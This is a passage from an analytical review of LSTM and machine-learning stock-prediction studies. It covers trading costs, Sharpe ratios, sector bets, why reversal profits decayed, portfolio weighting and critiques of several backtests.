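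The 60-day window also leaves some overlap. A forecast made at the start of January uses returns from the previous autumn, which belong to the validation data that determined when training stopped. That is equally harmless. A leak should also have raised the 2017 accuracy, yet Döbelt broadly reproduced the accuracy figures, though not the profits, without the overlap.

### Profit at 2 basis points, loss at 5

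The table gives averages over 6,793 trading days. Costs are 2 basis points per half-turn on changes to the portfolio. The first two rows show three-layer networks, and the last shows a one-layer network.

| Version | Accuracy, traded shares | Accuracy, all shares | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
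| Base LSTM | 52.2% | 50.5% | 0.091% | 0.033% | 1.26 | 0.39 |
| With sector labels | 52.5% | 50.6% | 0.100% | 0.053% | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| With macroeconomic data | 52.4% | 50.4% | 0.084% | 0.028% | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Over the same years a random forest earned 0.041% a day after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.53, and the US market earned 0.049%, with a ratio of 0.52.

The signal before costs is statistically significant. Even if all 20 picks on a given day were right or wrong together, the 52.2% accuracy would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, putting it 3.6 standard errors above guessing. The base LSTM's average return before costs has a t-statistic of 7.1.

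Döbelt does not calculate break-even costs, but they can be worked out from the table. A charge of 2 basis points per half-turn cost the base LSTM 5.8 basis points a day, so it made about 2.9 half-turns a day for each dollar held on each side, compared with four for a portfolio that replaces everything. Dividing its return of 9.1 basis points by 2.9 gives a break-even cost of about 3.1 basis points per half-turn. The sector version made about 2.35 half-turns and breaks even at about 4.3 basis points, while the break-even cost for the 2017 study's LSTM was 11.5.

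At the 5 basis points that Fischer and Krauss charged, the base LSTM would have lost about 0.054% a day, or 14% a year without compounding. The sector version would have lost about 0.018% a day, or 4% a year. Döbelt also reports 16 designs with different depths and inputs, and none would have broken even at that cost.

The case for a trading cost of 2 basis points rests largely on a study of one institutional investor's actual orders by Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz, in which orders of 0.01% to 0.03% of a day's trading volume barely moved the price. For a share that trades $500 million a day, such an order is worth $50,000 to $150,000. Ten of them make a long side of $0.5 million to $1.5 million. An account of that size might well pay 2 basis points if it had institutional market access. A fund with $100 million on each side would have to place far larger orders, which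 would push prices against it.

Most of the profit also came from selling short. After costs, the base LSTM earned 0.028% a day on its short positions and only 0.006% on its long ones. Taken at face value, the ten shares the network ranked highest returned about 1.5% a year after costs, while the market returned about 12%. An investor who could not sell short would have had no use for the forecasts. A short seller would also have paid to borrow the shares, and a fee of 1% a year would take 0.4 basis points a day, about an eighth of the base LSTM's remaining profit.

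Döbelt lowers the strategy's Sharpe ratios by subtracting the risk-free rate, about 2% a year, from returns before dividing by the standard deviation. This is arguably unfair, because a long-short portfolio pays for its purchases largely with the proceeds of its short sales, and the cash it posts as collateral earns roughly the risk-free rate. Without the subtraction, the ratios after costs would be about 0.50 for the base LSTM and 0.81 for the sector version.

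### Differences too small to measure

The sector version's lead over the base LSTM in Sharpe ratio is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.045), but its leads over the random forest (p = 0.204) and the market (p = 0.177) could easily be luck. A Sharpe ratio measured over 27 years has a standard error of roughly 1/√27, or 0.19. For two unrelated investments with ratios of 0.69 and 0.52, the difference would be two standard errors above zero only after about 300 years of data.

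The choice of design matters about as much as the gap. At one, two, three and five layers, the sector version had ratios after costs of 0.34, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.55. The three-layer network in the table is the best of these, although Döbelt chose it for its error on the validation data, not its profit. The four ratios average 0.51, which is about the market's ratio, while the base LSTM averages 0.29. The sector labels helped at every depth, but the published 0.69 is higher than an investor who picked a depth in advance should have expected. The comparison also doesn't vary the network's random starting weights.

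A long-short strategy can improve a portfolio without beating the market. If the base LSTM were uncorrelated with the market, splitting risk equally between the two would have given a Sharpe ratio of about 0.64, against 0.52 for the market alone. The 0.64 figure uses the 27-year average. The yearly results make it plausible that the strategy's Sharpe ratio has been close to zero since 2009, in which case the same split would have lowered the investor's ratio to 0.37.

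### More accurate, less profitable

The version with macroeconomic data chose the right side of the median more often than the random forest did, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Choosing between the two by accuracy would still have led to the worse investment, because that version's Sharpe ratio after costs was about half as high (0.27 against 0.53), though the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.083).

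Part of the reason is risk. Accuracy doesn't reflect volatility or returns. The macroeconomic version earned less than the base LSTM, and its Sharpe ratio implies an annual volatility of about 19%, compared with 17% for the base LSTM.

The base LSTM has the same weakness compared with the 2017 results. On the shares it traded, it beat guessing by 2.2 percentage points, about half the 4.3 that Fischer and Krauss found, but its return before costs was a fifth of theirs. If its right and wrong picks were equally far from the median return, that distance would have to be only about 1% to produce its return. Volatile shares usually move more than that in a day, so the network was probably right more often on small moves and wrong more often on large ones.

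A less accurate network can also earn more after costs if it trades less. The least accurate of the 16 designs, a five-layer network with both sector labels and macroeconomic data, was right on 51.4% of its picks and had the lowest return before costs, 0.065% a day. It made only about 1.45 half-turns a day, half as many as the base LSTM, so it kept 0.036% after costs, slightly more than the base LSTM's 0.033%. Its break-even cost of about 4.5 basis points is the highest of the 16. Döbelt suggests that the macroeconomic series lead the network to pick the same shares for several days in a row, which reduces trading. The sector labels also reduce trading. After costs, the sector version earns 2.0 basis points a day more than the base LSTM, and about 1.1 of those come from trading less.

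### The sector bets of 2007 and 2003

The handicap for each sector stays fixed for a whole trading year. Döbelt measured it as the amount the embedding alone adds to the score for class 1 relative to class 0. For energy companies in 2007 the figure was 0.14, which would raise a probability of 50% to 53.5%. On such noisy data the network's predictions are rarely far from 50%, so an increase of 3.5 percentage points was enough to fill the long side of the portfolio with energy stocks. Energy's share of the long positions was 88 percentage points higher than its share of the short ones, although only 31 of the roughly 500 companies were in that sector.

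The size of each sector's push had a correlation of 0.97 with the sector's returns over the three training years. In effect, the network had learned to favor sectors that had recently done well. In 2007 energy shares returned 37%, while consumer cyclicals, which the network mostly sold short, lost 19%. The sector version beat the base LSTM on every measure that year, even though real estate, which had the second-largest positive push, lost 16% as the housing market turned down.

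Four years earlier the same mechanism had failed. The network for 2003 had trained on the technology crash, so it favoured utilities and healthcare and sold technology short. Utilities were over-represented among the long positions by 64 percentage points, and technology among the short positions by 68. When the market recovered, technology shares rose 54% and utilities 15%. Across sectors, the correlation between how strongly the network favoured a sector and that sector's return for the year was −0.91.

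Neither year is typical. Averaged over all 27 years, the correlation between the network's sector preferences and the sectors' later returns was only 0.076. Döbelt finds that the sector version beat the base LSTM by more in years when its preferences proved right, with correlations of about 0.4. This confirms the mechanism but does not help an investor, who cannot tell in advance which years those will be. The network sets its sector preferences once a year, so the record contains only 27 such bets, even though it covers thousands of trading days.

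A constant push may also be a poor use of sector labels. Reversal can be measured relative to a share's own industry, so that a bank counts as a loser only if it has fallen more than other banks. *Short Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* reports that reversals measured this way are stronger than ordinary ones, though they too have faded since 2000 for all but the smallest companies. The sector version cannot learn this comparison because its inputs don't include the returns of other companies in the industry.

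### The decline after 2008

In the first trading years, the base LSTM, the sector version and the random forest all had Sharpe ratios above 4. The ratios later fell but still averaged about 2 up to 2008. After that, none of the three earned as much as 0.1% a day in any year except 2020, and in some years they lost money. The random forest did little better than zero from 2018 to 2024, and in 2021 it was right on fewer than half of its picks. A Sharpe ratio from a single year has a standard error of about 1, so one bad year would mean little, but 16 years with only one strong year are hard to explain by chance.

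The 0.1% ceiling puts an upper limit on the base LSTM's break-even cost in every year from 2016 to 2024 except 2020. Döbelt does not state whether the yearly returns are before or after costs. At 2.9 half-turns a day, the limit is 3.4 basis points if they are before costs, or about 5.4 if they already include the charge of 2 basis points.

The base LSTM's largest peak-to-trough loss after costs was 83%, compared with 56% for the sector version and 55% for the market. The base LSTM lost 12.7% on its worst day, and its annual volatility was lower than the market's, so the 83% loss must have built up over years of small losses.

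Returns were highest in crisis years. The base LSTM earned its highest daily return in 2008, and 2020, the year of the COVID-19 crash, stands out from the years around it. This fits Nagel's account of reversal profits as compensation for market making. The risks were also worst in crises. The random forest's portfolio, for example, lost 16.7% on 9 March 2020. A constant trading cost of 2 basis points is least realistic in crisis months, so the profits of 2008 and 2020 are probably the most overstated in the series.

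The two studies disagree about the years they share by more than the paper's remark that the returns "differ by some margin" suggests. With a constant $1 invested each day, the 2017 study's LSTM gained about $8.50 before trading costs, or $4 after them, between 2001 and 2009. Döbelt's base LSTM gained only about $6.20 before costs over all 27 years. After costs, the random forest gained $5.60 from 2001 to 2009 in the 2017 study, but only about $2.80 over 27 years in Döbelt's, which assumed much lower costs.

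The shorter window and deeper network therefore cannot fully explain the gap, because a random forest has neither layers nor a memory. Differences in the data or in how the trades were simulated are more likely causes, but the published details do not settle it. Much of the drop from 0.46% a day to 0.091% must come from this unexplained difference between the two studies rather than from decay over time. The evidence for decay is that returns fall over time within each study.

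### Why the profits faded

Döbelt concludes that the decline is lasting. Results from 2022 support this, since the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth and prices swung widely, yet the strategy performed far worse than it had in 2008 or 2020.

The decline was already clear by 2010, so the publication of the LSTM strategy in 2017 cannot have caused it. *Evolution of short-term contrarian profits* (2023) finds that profits from a simpler strategy, buying recent losers and selling recent winners, have also largely vanished since 2000.

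Wider use of such strategies in general is a more plausible explanation. Khandani and Lo attribute the record losses that many quantitative hedge funds suffered at once in the week of 6 August 2007 to the forced sale of one or more large portfolios, which hurt other funds because they held similar positions. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* links the decline in profits from well-known patterns in US share returns to growth in hedge funds' assets, short selling and trading volume. A strategy that combined the main patterns earned about half as much after the switch to decimal prices.

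More recent evidence on crowding is mixed. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) measures crowding by the number of strategies launched in the same year and category, and finds that strategies launched into a crowded field did not deteriorate more than others on average. The number of launches is only a rough proxy for the money chasing a pattern, so this weakens the case for crowding but doesn't rule it out. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracks a strategy built on TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, and finds that its returns shrink steadily, with no abrupt change when either version of the model was published. The paper attributes the decline to wider adoption, but a pattern fading for some other reason would look the same.

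Cheaper trading is the best-supported explanation. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, summarises a 2024 study in which Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors examined 204 long-short strategies from 1956 to 2021. Improvements in liquidity, above all the switch to decimal prices, were associated with 61% of the decline in the strategies' returns, and publication with much less. The link is a correlation and these strategies trade monthly, but it probably holds for daily reversal too, because narrower spreads reduce what market makers earn. Lower costs also let traders act on patterns that were once too small to trade profitably, which shrinks those patterns further.

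The break-even costs fit this explanation. The 2017 study's LSTM broke even at about 19 basis points in the 1990s and about 9 in the 2000s, and the new base LSTM breaks even at about 3. Trading costs fell over the same years, and Fama's softer version of market efficiency would predict that the two fall together. The drop from 9 to 3 is uncertain, though, because the gap between the two studies is unexplained.

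Cheaper trading and wider use are hard to separate, because low costs helped draw the hedge funds in. The distinction hardly matters to an investor, since neither looks likely to reverse. A change in the market's behaviour, such as calmer prices, could reverse, and the 2020 result suggests that the strategy may again be very profitable in a panic.

### Monthly forecasts and hard-to-trade shares

Machine learning may do better outside the S&P 500, whose shares are the cheapest to trade. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested this on thousands of US shares. They used an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers instead of an LSTM, and gave it company characteristics as well as past returns. Each month from 1987 to 2017, the strategy bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

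The table comes from the internet appendix by Avramov and colleagues. Its portfolios weight all shares equally, and its returns are before trading costs. The last column shows the return left after removing the part due to exposure to six common factors, including the market, company size and momentum.

| Shares included | Return a month | Return after six-factor adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
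| Without microcaps, the very smallest companies | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| Rated companies, leaving out those near a downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% |

Leaving out microcaps, which were about two-fifths of the sample in 2017, halves the return and removes most of the return that the factors do not explain. Even with more weight on larger companies, the risk-adjusted return still fell by 62% without microcaps, 68% without unrated companies and 80% without distressed ones, finews.asia reports.

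The last row excludes companies for a year before and a year after a downgrade. No investor could have applied that filter, since nobody knows a year ahead which companies will be downgraded, but it does show where the profit came from. The shares that the network sold short returned 0.06% a month among all rated companies and 1.10% after this exclusion, so the network had made much of its money by betting against companies heading for financial trouble. Those shares are often expensive or impossible to borrow.

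Short-term reversal also performs poorly in this setting. In a breakdown of monthly machine-learning portfolios that Swedroe summarises, adding it raised the return by 41 basis points a month under standard assumptions but only 3 after trading costs.

Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, dispute the more pessimistic reading. They gave nine models up to 320 signals, admitted each signal only after researchers had published it, and charged costs based on actual bid-ask spreads from 2005 to 2021. Most of the models ended up with a Sharpe ratio no better than the market's. The best, an LSTM with one layer, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 after costs. Choosing the best of nine models after the fact inflates that figure, but the result suggests what an LSTM needs to perform well after costs. This one traded monthly and relied mainly on earnings events,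 cash-flow risk and valuation, giving little weight to signals from past prices.

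## From forecasts to portfolio weights: Indian sector portfolios and later tests

The long-short portfolios of Fischer and Krauss and of Döbelt use forecasts only to rank shares, and put the same amount into every share they pick. Most investors instead own a set of shares and must decide how much of each to hold. A forecast helps them decide only if they have it before they buy and it changes how much of each share they hold. Two papers from Praxis Business School in India present an LSTM as an aid to portfolio design, but neither meets this condition.

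### Seven Indian sectors

Sen, Mehtab and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Stock Price Prediction for Optimized Portfolio Design Using an LSTM Model*, built a portfolio of five large companies for each of seven sectors of India's National Stock Exchange. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each sector and kept the set with the highest Sharpe ratio on prices from 2016 to 2020. They then simulated investing 100,000 rupees in each portfolio on 1 January 2021 and holding it until 1 June.

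The LSTM did not affect the portfolio weights. It predicts a share's next closing price from the previous 50, and Sen and colleagues used it only on 31 May, to predict prices for 1 June. They multiplied those prices by the number of shares held to calculate a "predicted return" since January, which was close to the actual return. They conclude that the model is highly accurate.

Almost any model would have produced that agreement. Suppose a share cost 100 rupees in January and 125 on 31 May. If the model predicts 126 for the next day and the price turns out to be 124, the predicted return since January is 26% and the actual return is 24%. The model forecast only that last day and got its direction wrong, but the two returns are close because both include the 25% gain up to 31 May. The persistence forecast would have given a return of 25%.

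The table's forecast error is the gap between the portfolio's predicted and actual values on 1 June. That column and the last one, the return on five equal holdings, are calculated from the prices in the paper.

| Sector | Predicted return | Actual return | Forecast error on 1 June | Return with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | −0.4% | −0.5% | 0.1% | 18.0% |
| Consumer durables | 26.8% | 27.2% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
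| Healthcare | 15.3% | 14.7% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Information technology | 16.8% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 12.6% |
| Metals | 141.4% | 153.4% | 4.8% | 94.3% |
| Oil and gas | 124.8% | 146.1% | 8.7% | 74.1% |
| Everyday consumer goods | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The volatilities in the paper imply that these portfolios move by about 1.4% on an average day, so the persistence forecast should be off by about that much. The LSTM's average error was 2.3%. Seven forecasts for a single day are too few to rank the two methods, but they provide no evidence that the LSTM has skill.

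The largest errors came from two shares that had risen sharply. Adani Total Gas rose from 377 to 1,441 rupees in the five months, and the LSTM's forecast was 10% too low. Adani Enterprises rose from 491 to 1,416, and the forecast was 5% too low. The LSTM for Tesla similarly lagged behind the price.

The paper also does not specify which dates the researchers used to scale Adani Total Gas's share price. The network's final output lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot predict a price above the top of the range that they scaled to that interval. A forecast of 1,295 rupees for a share that cost 377 in January therefore implies that the range included prices from 2021. This is harmless if the range ended on 31 May, but it is a data leak if the range included 1 June.

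Sen and colleagues used later information to choose the companies. They took the five with the largest weights in each sector index from an exchange report dated 30 July 2021, two months after the holding period. A company's index weight grows with its share price, so a company whose share price had nearly quadrupled was more likely to be chosen. Adani Total Gas supplied 96% of the profit in oil and gas, and Adani Enterprises supplied 85% of the profit in metals.

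The same two shares account for the optimised portfolios' lead over equal weights. Across all seven sectors, the optimised portfolios returned 51% on average, compared with 33% for equal weights. Without the metals and oil and gas sectors, the optimised portfolios averaged 12.1% and equal weights 12.8%.

A companion paper, *Robust Portfolio Design and Stock Price Prediction Using an Optimized LSTM Model* (Sen, Mondal and Nath, 2022), repeats the design with ten shares in each of four sectors and a six-month holding period. It also tests an "eigen portfolio", whose weights are based on the main patterns in which the shares move together. This portfolio did better than the optimised one in two sectors. For state-owned banks, the paper compares a predicted return of 51.7% with the optimised portfolio's actual 56.0%, but the prediction uses the eigen portfolio's holdings, which returned 54.3%.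 Applied to the optimised portfolio's holdings, the same price forecasts give about 57.6%. The error is easy to miss because the forecasts were made one day before the end of the holding period, so the predicted return is close to the actual return with either set of holdings.

### How a small forecast error becomes a large position

The standard method for turning forecasts into weights is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It looks for the best trade-off between a portfolio's expected return and its variance. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, give the solution for an investor who faces no limits on the weights:

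w = (1/2λ) Σ⁻¹μ

Here w is the list of weights, μ the list of expected returns, and λ a number that is larger for investors who dislike risk more. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each share's return varies and how each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. For two shares with equal volatility and a correlation of ρ, the weights are proportional to

μ₁ − ρμ₂ and μ₂ − ρμ₁

With a correlation of 0.8 and expected returns of 5% each, both expressions equal 1 and the split is 50/50. If the first forecast rises to 6%, the expressions become 2 and 0.2, and the split is about 91/9. At 7% they become 3 and −0.6, so the formula puts 125% of the money into the first share and sells the second short for 25%. The formula treats highly correlated shares as near substitutes and moves almost everything into the one with the slightly higher forecast. With a correlation of zero, a forecast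 of 6% against 5% would only shift the split to 55/45.

Nobody can reliably forecast a share's return to within one percentage point. If both shares have a volatility of 30% a year, the difference between their returns has a volatility of about 19%, so a ten-year average of that difference has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The weights move from 50/50 to 91/9 in response to a gap of one point, a sixth of that error.

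DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) give an extreme example in *1/N*. Two shares each have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.99, so the right split is 50/50. An investor who estimates a 9% return for one of them would put 635% in that share and −535% in the other.

The formula also explains why a lower forecast error need not give a better portfolio. With true expected returns μ and forecasts μ̂, the investor loses an amount proportional to

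(μ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ̂)

If the forecasts for the two shares with a correlation of 0.8 are both one point too high, the investor holds somewhat too much of both. If one is a point too high and the other a point too low, the loss is nine times as large, because the forecast difference between the shares is now wrong by two points. Training on squared error treats the two mistakes as equal because their mean squared error is the same.

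Lee and colleagues therefore trained models on a blend of squared error and the loss in portfolio quality. The models used 60 days of returns for 30 or 100 large US companies, with data from 2010 to 2024. Models trained on a blend forecast returns less accurately than those trained on squared error alone, but had a higher Sharpe ratio in 20 of 24 comparisons. The evidence for any particular blend is much weaker, because the best one varied across settings. Models trained only on portfolio quality produced very concentrated portfolios, and without a cap on weights they put everything into a single stock.

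### The equal-weight portfolio

Investors commonly reduce this sensitivity in two ways. The first, shrinkage, moves each forecast part of the way towards the average of all of them. If forecasts of 6% and 5% move four-fifths of the way to 5.5%, they become 5.6% and 5.4%, and the split changes from 91/9 to 58/42. The second, blunter method is to limit the weights. A ban on short selling turns the 125/−25 portfolio into 100/0, and a cap of 60% per share turns it into 60/40. Ranking shares and buying equal amounts of the top ten is a cruder version of the same idea, since it ignores the size of the forecasts.

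An investor who doesn't trust forecasts at all can do without them by putting an equal share of the money in each asset. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 optimising models, including some that used various kinds of shrinkage or limited short selling. Across seven datasets, none was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, trading volume or risk-adjusted return.

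The main reason, according to the 2006 draft, is that errors in expected returns did far more damage than errors in covariances, and they shrink very slowly as data accumulate. For assets with the characteristics of US shares, plain mean-variance optimisation would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Researchers normally use 60 or 120 months.

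Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, reran the comparison on six of the datasets, extended to 2023, with trading costs of 0.5%. For ten US industries plus the whole market, the mean-variance portfolio would have had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.90 if an investor had known the average returns and covariances of the whole period in advance. With estimates from the previous 120 months instead, the ratio fell to 0.22, against 0.76 for equal weights. Optimisation did better on some other datasets. On 24 portfolios that group shares by characteristics such as company size and momentum, the same method reached 1.46, against 0.67 for equal weights. More methods beat equal weights than in the original study, but none did so on every dataset.

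Most of these datasets consist of industries, countries or other broad groups of shares. Individual shares are noisier, so their expected returns are even harder to estimate.

All these methods estimate expected returns from past averages. An LSTM could in principle supply better estimates, and an equally weighted portfolio is the benchmark for testing whether it does.

### LSTM forecasts in a reinforcement-learning allocator

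Instead of a formula, a second network can learn how to use the forecasts. Kevin and Yugopuspito (2025), in *Hybrid LSTM and PPO Networks for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, took this approach with weekly data from 2018 to 2024 on US and Indonesian shares, the ten-year US Treasury yield and ten cryptocurrencies. A separate LSTM for each asset predicts the next weekly return from the last 30. The LSTMs train on the first 70% of the data, which is also the only data used to set the scaling, and then forecast week by week through the test period.

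The second network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Each week it takes recent returns, the current portfolio weights and the LSTM forecasts as inputs, and scores every asset. The portfolio holds the 5, 10 or 30 highest-scoring assets, with more money in those that score higher. The reward is the logarithm of the week's growth after a charge of 0.1% of the value traded and a small penalty for each asset held. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour, so that a few lucky weeks don't undo earlier learning.

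The table gives results for 2024. "LSTM alone" buys the assets with the highest forecasts, and "allocator alone" is the reinforcement-learning program without the forecasts.

| Assets held | Return, LSTM alone | Return, allocator alone | Return, both | Sharpe ratio, LSTM alone | Sharpe ratio, allocator alone | Sharpe ratio, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.0% | 5.8% | 25.4% | −0.06 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
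| 10 | −0.9% | 20.2% | 9.8% | −0.02 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 15.8% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Kevin and Yugopuspito write that the forecasts consistently raised returns, but the ten-asset portfolio's return was half as large with the forecasts as without them. Averaged over the three portfolio sizes, the Sharpe ratio was 0.66 with the forecasts and 0.62 without them. A one-year test is too short to detect a difference of 0.04, or even one of 0.5. The largest peak-to-trough loss was deeper with the forecasts at every portfolio size.

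The comparison with simple portfolios is unreliable. The paper reports a return of 0.4% for equal weights and 6.8% for the S&P 500, and gives the index a Sharpe ratio of 0.0034. The index's reported return and volatility imply a ratio of 0.34, and the other simple portfolios' ratios are also about 100 times too small. The index actually rose by about 23% in 2024, and eight of the nine portfolios in the table earned less. The ninth, with five assets and both networks, had roughly twice the index's volatility.

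Two choices in the data also distort the results. The cryptocurrencies are the ten largest on 1 May 2025, after the test had ended, so the list favours coins that had done well. The study also treats the Treasury yield as a bond price. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so an asset that tracks the yield gains when real bonds lose. Kevin and Yugopuspito credit the combined system with moving into "bonds" during the crash of early 2020, but yields plunged then, so the move would have lost money on this series. The crash also falls in the training period, as does nearly all of the 2022 slump in cryptocurrencies, so neither is an out-of-sample test.

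An LSTM can also skip the forecast and produce the weights directly. *Enhancing Portfolio Optimization with Deep Learning Insights* (2026) replicates a University of Oxford study of this approach and reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.83, close to the original's 1.86 and above that of a mean-variance portfolio. Producing the weights directly avoids turning small forecast errors into large positions. However, the network adjusts the portfolio weights daily, and the study uses a trading cost of only 0.01% on each change, a tenth of the cost in the PPO study.

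### Shares or Treasury bills

The most favourable evidence for LSTMs in portfolio design concerns the simpler decision of how to divide money between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. *Deep Learning, Predictability, and Optimal Portfolio Returns* (Babiak and Baruník, 2020) uses neural networks to predict the index's return above the bill rate from 12 economic and financial variables, such as the dividend yield, interest rates and inflation. The networks train on the previous ten years of monthly data, and an investor resets the split every quarter from 1955 to 2018. The share in the index can range from −100% (a short position) to 200% (with borrowed money).

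The benchmark investor assumes the expected return never changes. Babiak and Baruník compare the two investors by certainty-equivalent return, the guaranteed return that would satisfy an investor as much as the risky portfolio does. The table converts their monthly Sharpe ratios to annual ones.

| Setting | Certainty equivalent, LSTM | Certainty equivalent, benchmark | Sharpe ratio, LSTM | Sharpe ratio, benchmark |
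|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trading costs | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Costs of 0.1% | 9.6% | 4.7% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Costs of 0.5% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| No borrowing or short selling, before costs | 7.8% | 4.7% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Split reset once a year, before costs | 5.6% | 4.5% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 2010 to 2018 only, before costs | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The gain remains after trading costs because the strategy trades so little. The LSTM investor trades about a third of the portfolio's value each month, so a charge of 0.1% takes about 0.4% a year. Döbelt's base LSTM picks shares daily, and its trading costs come to about 15% a year at a charge of 0.02%.

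Forecast errors also do less damage when there is only one risky asset. Its weight is roughly μ/(γσ²), where μ is the expected return above the bill rate, γ is the investor's risk aversion and σ is the volatility of the index. With Babiak and Baruník's γ of 4, a volatility of 15% and a μ of 5%, the investor puts 56% into shares. Raising μ to 6% increases that to 67%, whereas the same one-point change moved the two-share portfolio from 50/50 to 91/9.

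Market timing has little in common with picking stocks. Fischer and Krauss's median target removes market-wide movement, while Babiak and Baruník forecast only that movement, mostly from slow-moving economic variables, so success at one task is no evidence of success at the other. The market-timing test also has far less data, with about 256 quarterly decisions in 64 years.

The advantage comes from neural networks in general more than from the LSTM. An ordinary network with a single hidden layer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.57, and when the investor reset the split only once a year, all three ordinary networks did better than the LSTM. With quarterly resets, the LSTM's forecasts were the least accurate of the four, explaining 1.6% of the variance in returns against 5–7% for the others, but the LSTM investor had the highest certainty equivalent. Babiak and Baruník find the largest gains in recessions,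 when the LSTM investor's certainty equivalent was 27% and the benchmark's was 3%.

The LSTM's lead over the benchmark is statistically significant in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s but in no decade since, and from 2010 to 2018 the LSTM did worse. No investor could have used an LSTM in those early decades, because the network dates from 1997. The 12 variables come from a 2008 study of predictors that earlier researchers had proposed, so an investor in 1955 could not have known to choose them. Babiak and Baruník do find a significant gain from 1969 to 2018 when they train the LSTM on 20 years of data instead of ten, with a certainty equivalent of 7.3% against 4.6%.

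## Rheinmetall, BAE Systems and the number of strategies tried

Babiak and Baruník's networks used variables that nobody in 1955 would have known to pick. Choices made with hindsight can inflate the results of any backtest, even one that makes each forecast using only earlier data. Spulbăr and Ene (2025) took care to keep dates in order in *Rolling Walk-Forward LSTM for Daily Stock-Return Prediction in European Defence Markets*. They tested an LSTM on two shares, the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the British defence company BAE Systems, and its trading rule clearly beat buy-and-hold on Rheinmetall. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the share and how many other designs they tried.

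### A fixed rule for two defence shares

The data are daily prices from January 2020 to October 2025. The LSTM has 32 cells, reads 60 days of 18 series computed from prices and trading volume, and predicts the next day's return. Spulbăr and Ene retrain it every 20 trading days on the previous 756 days, scaling the inputs with statistics from that window alone. Each time, they fit roughly 6,500 weights to about 600 training examples, or about 11 weights for each example. Fischer and Krauss had about 93 examples for each weight.

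The trading rule buys the share when the predicted return is above a threshold and otherwise holds cash. For each share, Spulbăr and Ene chose the threshold that gave the highest Sharpe ratio on the first half of the out-of-sample forecasts, then kept it fixed for the second half, from July 2024 to October 2025. The thresholds were 0.22% for Rheinmetall and 0.32% for BAE. Each purchase or sale costs 0.05%, the same rate Fischer and Krauss charged, so buying and later selling costs 0.10%.

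| Share and period | Days | Return, LSTM rule | Return, buy and hold | Sharpe ratio, LSTM rule | Sharpe ratio, buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheinmetall, first half | 313 | 53.3% | 62.9% | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Rheinmetall, second half | 313 | 100.6% | 95.7% | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| BAE Systems, first half | 329 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| BAE Systems, second half | 329 | 22.5% | 37.5% | 1.05 | 0.94 |

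The rule made 51 trades in Rheinmetall and 18 in BAE during the first half. Spulbăr and Ene also report about 51 for Rheinmetall in the second half, which may be the same figure repeated, and they give no second-half count for BAE. Making 51 purchases and sales would cost only about 5% over 15 months, so trading costs matter far less here than for a portfolio that changes daily.

The two halves of each buy-and-hold record add up to the figure given for the whole period, so the returns are sums of daily returns, not compounded gains. With compounding, Rheinmetall's 95.7% would be at least 130%. The BAE rule's Sharpe ratio of 1.05 exceeds buy-and-hold's 0.94, although Spulbăr and Ene write that it does not. The rule therefore earned less than buy-and-hold on BAE, but more relative to the risk it took.

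### One success in two

The LSTM correctly predicted the direction of Rheinmetall's next move on 54.0% of the 626 out-of-sample days. But Rheinmetall was rising so fast that, if its returns followed a bell curve, it should have gained on about 54% of days anyway. For BAE the LSTM was right on 51.1% of days, against about 52.5% for always predicting a rise. Spulbăr and Ene compare their forecasts with two baselines, a return of zero and a repeat of today's return. They call the second baseline persistence, but the usual persistence forecast is an unchanged price, which is much harder to beat. If returns are unpredictable, repeating today's return gives twice the squared error of predicting zero.

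The trading results are better evidence of skill than the accuracy. The volatility implied by the table suggests that the rule held Rheinmetall on about two-thirds of the days in the second half. A rule that held it on a random two-thirds of those days would have earned about 65% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45. That ratio is excellent, but it comes entirely from the choice of share. The LSTM rule earned 100.6%, and random timing would do at least as well about one time in 20. On BAE, random timing would do at least as well as the rule about one time in five.

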